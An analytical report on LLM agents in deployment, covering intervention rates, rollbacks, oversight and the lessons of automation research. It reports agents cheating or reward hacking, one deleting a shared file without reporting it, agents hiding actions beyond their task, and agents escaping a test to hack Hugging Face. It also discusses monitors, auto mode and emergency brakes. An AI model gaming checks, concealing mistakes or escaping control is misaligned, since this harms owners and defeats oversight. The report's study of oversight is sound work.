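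In the cost condition, Mayer compares the price of one rescue, *h*, with the computing cost of letting the agent keep trying. When the rescue is cheaper, a company that wants to save money should hand over the task sooner, which raises *r*. A high intervention rate can therefore result from a sensible choice rather than signal that the agent is about to fail.

Other companies' agents can send tasks to Duckbill, which gives each one to the cheapest model or person able to do it. Duckbill advertises in *The human API for AI agents* that it raises an agent's completion rate from 60% to 95%. If that is accurate, and the agent still finishes its original 60%, Duckbill completes about 37% of the finished tasks. Duckbill's own models may handle some of those, so the share that people do could be lower. Duckbill also has a strong incentive to base its figures on tasks that agents are bad at.

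SpaceXAI's Grok Bot is an AI agent that phones businesses, negotiates bills and books appointments for paying subscribers, who bear the legal responsibility, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). If a bad call costs a subscriber money, the subscriber bears the loss *L*, so SpaceXAI can keep running the agent even if it isn't worth using for some customers. Those customers would have to stop using it themselves by cancelling their subscriptions, which they would only know to do if they discovered the mistake.

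### The case against extrapolating from robots

Robots are a poor guide to agents if agents improve much faster. Churi, the bedside assistant at Henn-na, stayed in service for four years while phones improved. An agent's owner can replace the language model and keep everything else, without shipping machines or rebuilding a store, so a fault that would have got a robot withdrawn may last only until the next model.

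Judgments about agents can become outdated quickly. In August 2025, Sherwin Wu, an engineering head at OpenAI, told an audience that agents hadn't lived up to their promise and that his daily work didn't feel very different with them (Fortune, 2025). By June 2026, changes to Meta's internal code had more than tripled in a year as its engineers used agents, although the gain in finished features was much smaller. New models have also overcome some basic faults. Ritchie and colleagues found that Amazon's Nova 2 Pro was substantially better than Nova 1 Pro, which had entered a customer's loyalty tier in the customer ID field. They think targeted training can fix such faults.

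This argument counts strongly against any prediction that agents will keep failing at particular tasks, and it also weakens the evidence from the surveys. In January 2026 Sinch asked companies about rollbacks at any earlier date, so some of the agents must have used models that are now several generations old.

The objection that models will improve is weaker against predictions about the other causes of withdrawal. A better model doesn't fix a faulty identity check, get an insurer to take a call, or show a city whether its robot prevents crime. Replacing a model also takes longer than changing a setting, because the owner has to test the new model with its own tools and data. McDonald's took well over a year to start restaurant tests of a successor to IBM's order-taking software.

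Rapid improvement may make failures more damaging. An owner who sees an agent succeed at small tasks will reasonably give it larger ones, with access to more systems. The failure rate can then drop while the average loss from each failure rises. Employees who rarely catch a mistake also have less reason to keep looking for one.

### Why capability doesn't settle trustworthiness

A capable agent can complete a task in a way its owner would never accept. In December 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the security startup Gray Swan reported how often 20 models cheat while working as agents. The share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

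Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report this, so the owner would have seen more free space and a completed task.

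| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

The figures for Fable, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). With only 25 scenarios, the gap between 0.8% and 1.1% means little, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance.

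Such rates could make an agent more expensive than the person it replaces. Suppose, using invented amounts, that a person does a task for $1.00 and an agent for $0.40, nobody notices the cheating, and each case costs the owner $10. The agent is worth keeping only if it cheats on fewer than 6% of tasks. The average total cost per task is $0.81 at a 4.1% cheating rate and $1.20 at 8.0%. Making the agent cheaper helps only a little, since even a free one would lose money above 10%. Real rates should be lower than Gray Swan's if most everyday tasks offer no tempting shortcut.

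Part of this evidence supports the optimists. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, made all seven of the models that cheated least, so better models can also be more honest. Cawley (2026) reports the same result in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, with a description that raises the question of whether this is "the end of reward hacking", the technical name for such cheating. But greater capability doesn't guarantee honesty. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen come from the same developer and generation, yet one cheated more than twice as often as the other. A company that replaces its agent's model after comparing only prices and coding scores could unknowingly make the agent much less trustworthy.

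A more capable agent can also do more damage when it cheats. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. A weaker agent might have tried the same shortcut and failed. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that the consequences of cheating could grow as agents become more capable, even if they cheat no more often.

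Such behavior also occurs outside tests. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the research nonprofit METR, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and did something to hide it. We can't tell how common this is without knowing how many tasks agents completed normally. But these cases show why a low intervention rate is weak evidence of safety, since an agent that hides a mistake won't ask for help with it.

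### Five predictions

The record supports some predictions about LLM agents up to the end of 2027. They are listed from the most secure to the least.

1. **Most owners will restrict a failed agent instead of abandoning it.** Owners of robots often kept a narrower role after a setback, and permissions are much easier to change than machines. This prediction is wrong if, among serious agent failures that become public in 2027 and have a known outcome, more than half lead the owner to remove the agent permanently and not replace it within six months.

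2. **Running cost alone will seldom send an agent's work back to people.** An owner with an expensive agent can usually try a cheaper model first, an option that Walmart and Amazon didn't have with their hardware. Several large companies returning work to employees because of computing or review costs, while cheaper models were available, would count against this. So would four consecutive quarters of growth in Revelio Labs' count of call center workers, which was still falling in October 2026.

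3. **Exposed data and unauthorized actions will cause more rollbacks than wrong answers.** Customers can often correct a wrong answer, and companies have been willing to tolerate some. The evidence is mixed, because hallucination and data exposure tied for first place among Sinch's North American respondents. An independent survey that also offered cost and customer rejection as answers would refute the prediction if it put wrong answers first.

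4. **A single fault will make several companies restrict their agents in the same week.** Few of the robots could fail this way, because most worked for one owner at a time. Many companies' agents now share a model or a supplier. If 2027 ends without such an event, the prediction has failed, and the risk from shared models was probably smaller than it looks today.

5. **People will still handle a substantial share of personal agents' phone calls.** The main obstacle is the reluctance of those who answer, which a better model may not change. But businesses may stop hanging up once such calls are routine, or use agents of their own to answer. The prediction fails if a major supplier shows that its agent completes at least 95% of calls to ordinary businesses with no human callers, the level that Meta's tests reached with people.

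## What the cases suggest about overseeing agents

An owner who restricts a failed agent instead of removing it usually puts a person in charge of part of its work. That person must notice when something is wrong and know what to do about it. Research on older automation suggests that both become harder as the machine improves.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined industrial plants and aircraft in which computers had taken over routine control. Designers automated the tasks they could and left the rest to people, who often had to watch the machine and take over when it failed.

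Taking over requires skill, and skills fade without practice. An operator who once ran the plant by hand but has since only monitored it may be clumsy in an emergency, when the job is harder than usual. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated systems of the time relied on former manual operators, who had skills that later generations would not have.

The operator also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone responding to an alarm hasn't had that preparation.

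When little happens on a display, even highly motivated people can't monitor it for more than about half an hour without their attention slipping. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the owner installed the computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person monitoring it can hardly judge whether each decision is right. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need human help, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

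A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Bainbridge found that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. Chemical plant operators often are under that pressure, but an engineer can often take an hour to review an agent's code before releasing it.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much and so missing its failures. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Abuse is automating a job without regard for how well people can do what remains. Commonwealth Bank came close to abuse in this sense when it cut 45 roles without properly considering how many calls its staff would still have to answer.

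False alarms are a common reason people stop using a system, and they often arise because designers ignore how rare the problem is. Suppose one agent action in 1,000 is dangerous, and an automated check flags 90% of the dangerous actions and 1% of the safe ones. In 100,000 actions, it will raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones. A reviewer who dismisses every alarm unread will be right about 92% of them but will miss all 90 dangerous actions the check caught.

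### How people supervise agents now

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines how developers kept agents under control between April and November 2025. It draws on 20 case studies and a survey with 306 responses, and its main survey results use the 86 responses about systems in production or pilots. Based on 60 of those 86 responses, 68% of agents ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five.

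The paper also reports that 74% of respondents depended primarily on human evaluation. That figure is based on only 31 responses, so the true share could be from about 57% to 86%. Respondents could choose several methods, and 52% also used a language model as a judge, so the answers show that most teams used human reviewers but not how heavily they relied on them.

The interviews show how teams limited the damage an agent could do. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One team let its agent write bug reports but not change the live system. Others tested an agent's changes in an isolated environment first, or deployed the agent to employees before customers. Pan and colleagues looked for successful deployments, partly through their own professional networks, so they can describe what agents that stayed in use have in common, but they can't show that short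 runs are why those agents stayed in use.

Newer data suggests that people approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience with an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, though it acknowledges experienced users may attempt harder tasks.

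Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

Approval can also mean very little. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission. Most requests were probably safe, so the company tested 1,053 paid professionals by replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The company also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which an automated check blocks risky actions. The published totals give this breakdown:

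| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%, but using both would have raised the total to only 89.6%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's. Adding a tired person to a good automated check may therefore achieve less than the separate catch rates suggest.

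As Bainbridge would have expected, the testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Developers might be more careful with their own code, since the testers had nothing to lose in a test environment. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted runs. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't work, but points out that 11% of the commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

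People scrutinize larger decisions more closely. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented. Many of those rejections were probably about preference rather than safety, but they show that people were reading the plans.

The main change since 2025 is that software does more of the step-by-step checking. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps. The number of steps before a person intervenes doesn't include automated checks, so it is becoming a less useful measure of oversight.

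### Why better agents can need more supervision

The time a company spends rescuing its agents is the number of tasks, multiplied by the share that need help and the time each rescue takes. A better agent reduces the share, but it may also persuade the company to automate many more tasks. These invented figures show the effect:

| | First agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per day | 10,000 | 100,000 |
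| Share passed to a person | 3% | 1% |
| Tasks passed to a person | 300 | 1,000 |
| Total time at six minutes each | 30 hours | 100 hours |
| Supervision per task | 10.8 seconds | 3.6 seconds |

The better agent needs a third as much supervision per task but more than three times as much in total. If each person has 375 minutes a day for this work, the company needs 16 people instead of five. The hard cases that remain may also take longer, as they do in call centers. At nine minutes each, they would take 150 hours.

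This is a reason not to cut the number of supervisors in proportion to the intervention rate. It isn't a reason to avoid the better agent, since people would need 10,000 hours a day to do all the tasks themselves. If the number of tasks stays at 10,000, the better agent needs only ten hours of help, so the forecast of demand matters as much as the quality of the agent.

Rescues cover only the problems that somebody notices. To estimate the rest, the company has to check a random sample of the tasks that the agent reported as complete. The sample size it needs barely depends on the total number of tasks. If 300 random tasks are all correct, the company can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%, whether there are 10,000 tasks or 100,000. Checking 300 tasks takes 30 hours at six minutes each.

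High volume also helps supervisors stay in practice, because 16 people handling 1,000 rescues a day see plenty of difficult cases. Supervisors are more likely to lose their skills at a small company whose agent needs help once a week, or at any company for a kind of failure that happens once a year.

### Ford and the cost of losing experts

In June 2026 Ford disclosed that it had hired 350 veteran engineers over the previous three years, some of them former employees and others from suppliers (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*). Its chief operating officer said the company had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted (TTNews, *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*).

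Some of Ford's most experienced engineers had left before the company could use their knowledge in its automated systems, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*. The new hires now run weekly design reviews, train younger staff and reprogram AI tools that weren't working. People kept as a fallback for when a system stops are therefore also useful while it runs, because those who can do the job without it are the ones who can tell what is wrong with it.

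Ford kept using AI. Its AI vision system checks details such as hose connections in 33 plants, and an operator corrects the faults it finds.

Hiring the 350 experts probably cost much less than the faults they were meant to prevent. At an assumed $200,000 each, they cost $70 million a year. Rogelberg reports that recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, so preventing about 1.5% of that would cover the cost of the experts. The bigger problem with losing experts may be the time it takes to replace them, during which the company keeps designing cars without their advice.

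Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's 2026 survey of new-car quality. The engineers don't deserve all the credit, because Ford also replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in engineering, supply and manufacturing, worked more closely with suppliers and overhauled its software testing (Ford, 2026). Infotainment improved the most, which Ford attributes to software. The survey covers only the first three months of ownership, and Ford was still the most recalled carmaker in America.

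### Stopping an agent mid-task

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft emphasizes human control and should guide model development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called it a constitution of sorts (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, Reuters, 2026). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

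A month later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed protections that don't depend on the model following such a code. *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) argues that companies should treat a model like a powerful employee who may make mistakes or come under someone else's control. They should "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", with limits on access and actions set outside the model. According to *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026), one of his seven rules is an emergency brake that always lets an authorized person stop a model in the middle of a task.

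Nadella is also wary of relying on models to check other models, because the owner can end up with one opaque system checking another. His objection applies to auto mode, even though auto mode did far better than the human testers. Fixed limits on access would still hold if the agent and the automated check made the same mistake. Microsoft sells security software, so it would benefit if companies followed Nadella's advice, but the argument for outside controls doesn't depend on who sells them.

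An emergency brake doesn't help with failures as fast as the nine-second database deletion. Bainbridge argued that when a process can fail within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and that nobody should build the process if an automatic response is impossible and failure would be unacceptable. A brake is more useful against an agent that is slowly issuing wrong refunds or has misunderstood a long task.

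Stopping an agent can also do damage. If it is halfway through moving customer records to a new system, switching it off may leave some records in both places and others in neither. Bainbridge similarly distinguished a plant that operators can simply shut down from an aircraft, which someone has to keep flying. Owners should test what happens when they stop an agent partway through its longest tasks.

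### Six measures and what they cost

#### Count all human work

Owners should record the time that people, including suppliers' staff, spend preparing, checking, rescuing and repairing an agent. They also need to compare the agent with existing software or with people doing the job. Only 39% of the teams in Pan and colleagues' survey had done so.

Keeping records takes time, and employees may object to closer monitoring, as Meta's did. Recording only one ordinary week each quarter would reduce both problems. It would miss most serious incidents, so the owner should record the work on those separately.

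#### Log enough to diagnose faults

A useful log includes what the agent saw and did, the model version, the agent's permissions at the time, and who approved what. Agents sometimes hide their mistakes, so the log has to be kept where the agent can't edit it. Nadella also calls for tamper-proof logs, according to Free Press Journal's *'Assume AI Models Are Compromised'*.

The strongest objection to full logs is that they create another store of private data. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of agents retrieved confidential information, and a full log would copy much of it. Owners can limit who reads the logs and delete them after a set period, but faults they discover later will then be harder to explain.

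#### Limit irreversible actions

Anthropic estimated in a February study that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 100,000 actions a day would take 800 irreversible ones. Reviewing those at two minutes each would take about 27 hours, compared with more than 3,300 hours to review everything. Amazon's reported double review of changes to critical systems similarly concentrates review on a subset of actions.

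Reviewers may still approve 800 requests without reading them. Making the action reversible is often better, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days, which takes only storage space. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. That is safer than any review, but it rules out some useful work, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that isolated environments need new configuration for each capability. The 0.8% is also uncertain, because a model made the classification, sometimes without a record of what happened next.

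#### Set stopping conditions before launch

Dublin ended its security robot program without having decided what result would justify keeping it. An owner who sets a limit before launch can less easily explain away a bad result. Auto mode, for example, goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

A strict limit will also sometimes stop a good agent. Suppose an agent normally gets 1% of tasks wrong, and its owner checks 300 tasks a week. Stopping the agent at seven errors in a week would cause nearly two false alarms a year. If the true error rate rose to 3%, the owner would have about an 80% chance of catching the change in the first week. Stopping at nine errors would cause a false alarm only about once in five years, but would lower that chance to 54%.

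Owners also can't write a limit for a failure they haven't imagined, so they will still need someone with the authority to stop an agent for a reason the limits don't cover.

#### Keep a fallback

A company that automates 100,000 tasks a day won't keep the 1,600 people needed to do them all by hand, but it can decide which tasks can't wait. If 2% are urgent, 32 people could handle them during an outage, twice the 16 who normally supervise the better agent.

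Those people need practice. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. A company could similarly send 0.5% of routine tasks to people, which would take another 50 hours a day. This is deliberately inefficient, and a manager under pressure to cut costs will see it as waste. It is easier to justify where an outage would harm people than where customers can wait a day. However, *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's argument to the usual remedies, including training and procedures, which can also make a problem worse.

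#### Disclose incidents fully

Cruise's incomplete account of its accident gave California a second reason to suspend the company's permits. Full disclosure also helps other companies that use the same model or supplier check for the same fault. A report should include the number of tasks the agent completed normally, so that readers can calculate a failure rate.

Disclosure can bring lawsuits, lost customers and attention from attackers. The risk of attack justifies withholding technical details until the owner has fixed the fault, but it doesn't justify waiting to tell regulators or the people affected. A company that reports everything will also look worse than a rival that reports nothing, so disclosure will probably remain incomplete unless regulators require it from everyone.

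### Whether frequent rollbacks are a bad sign

The number of rollbacks depends on how often agents fail and on how many of those failures their owners detect and act on. If one company's agents have 10 serious faults a year and it catches 9, while another's have 20 and it catches 6, the first company will have more rollbacks. But it will miss only 1 fault, compared with 14 at the second. Sinch's 81% figure for companies with mature safeguards could likewise reflect frequent failures, good detection, or both.

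Other measures, such as the time between the start of a fault and its discovery, can help to tell them apart. With the Instagram support tool, Meta was slow to detect the attack but quick to respond, and a count of rollbacks would show neither.

A rollback is more reassuring when it follows a company's own checks than when it follows customer complaints or press reports. Repeated rollbacks for the same fault are a bad sign no matter who found it, because they suggest that the owner keeps restarting the agent without repairing it.

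A company with no rollbacks may have excellent agents, or its reviewers may be missing the agents' errors. The company can test this by planting known errors among the agents' completed tasks and counting how many the reviewers find. This takes reviewers' time, and the company has to remove the planted errors before they reach a customer. But if reviewers find only two of 20, the lack of rollbacks is very weak evidence that the agents work well.
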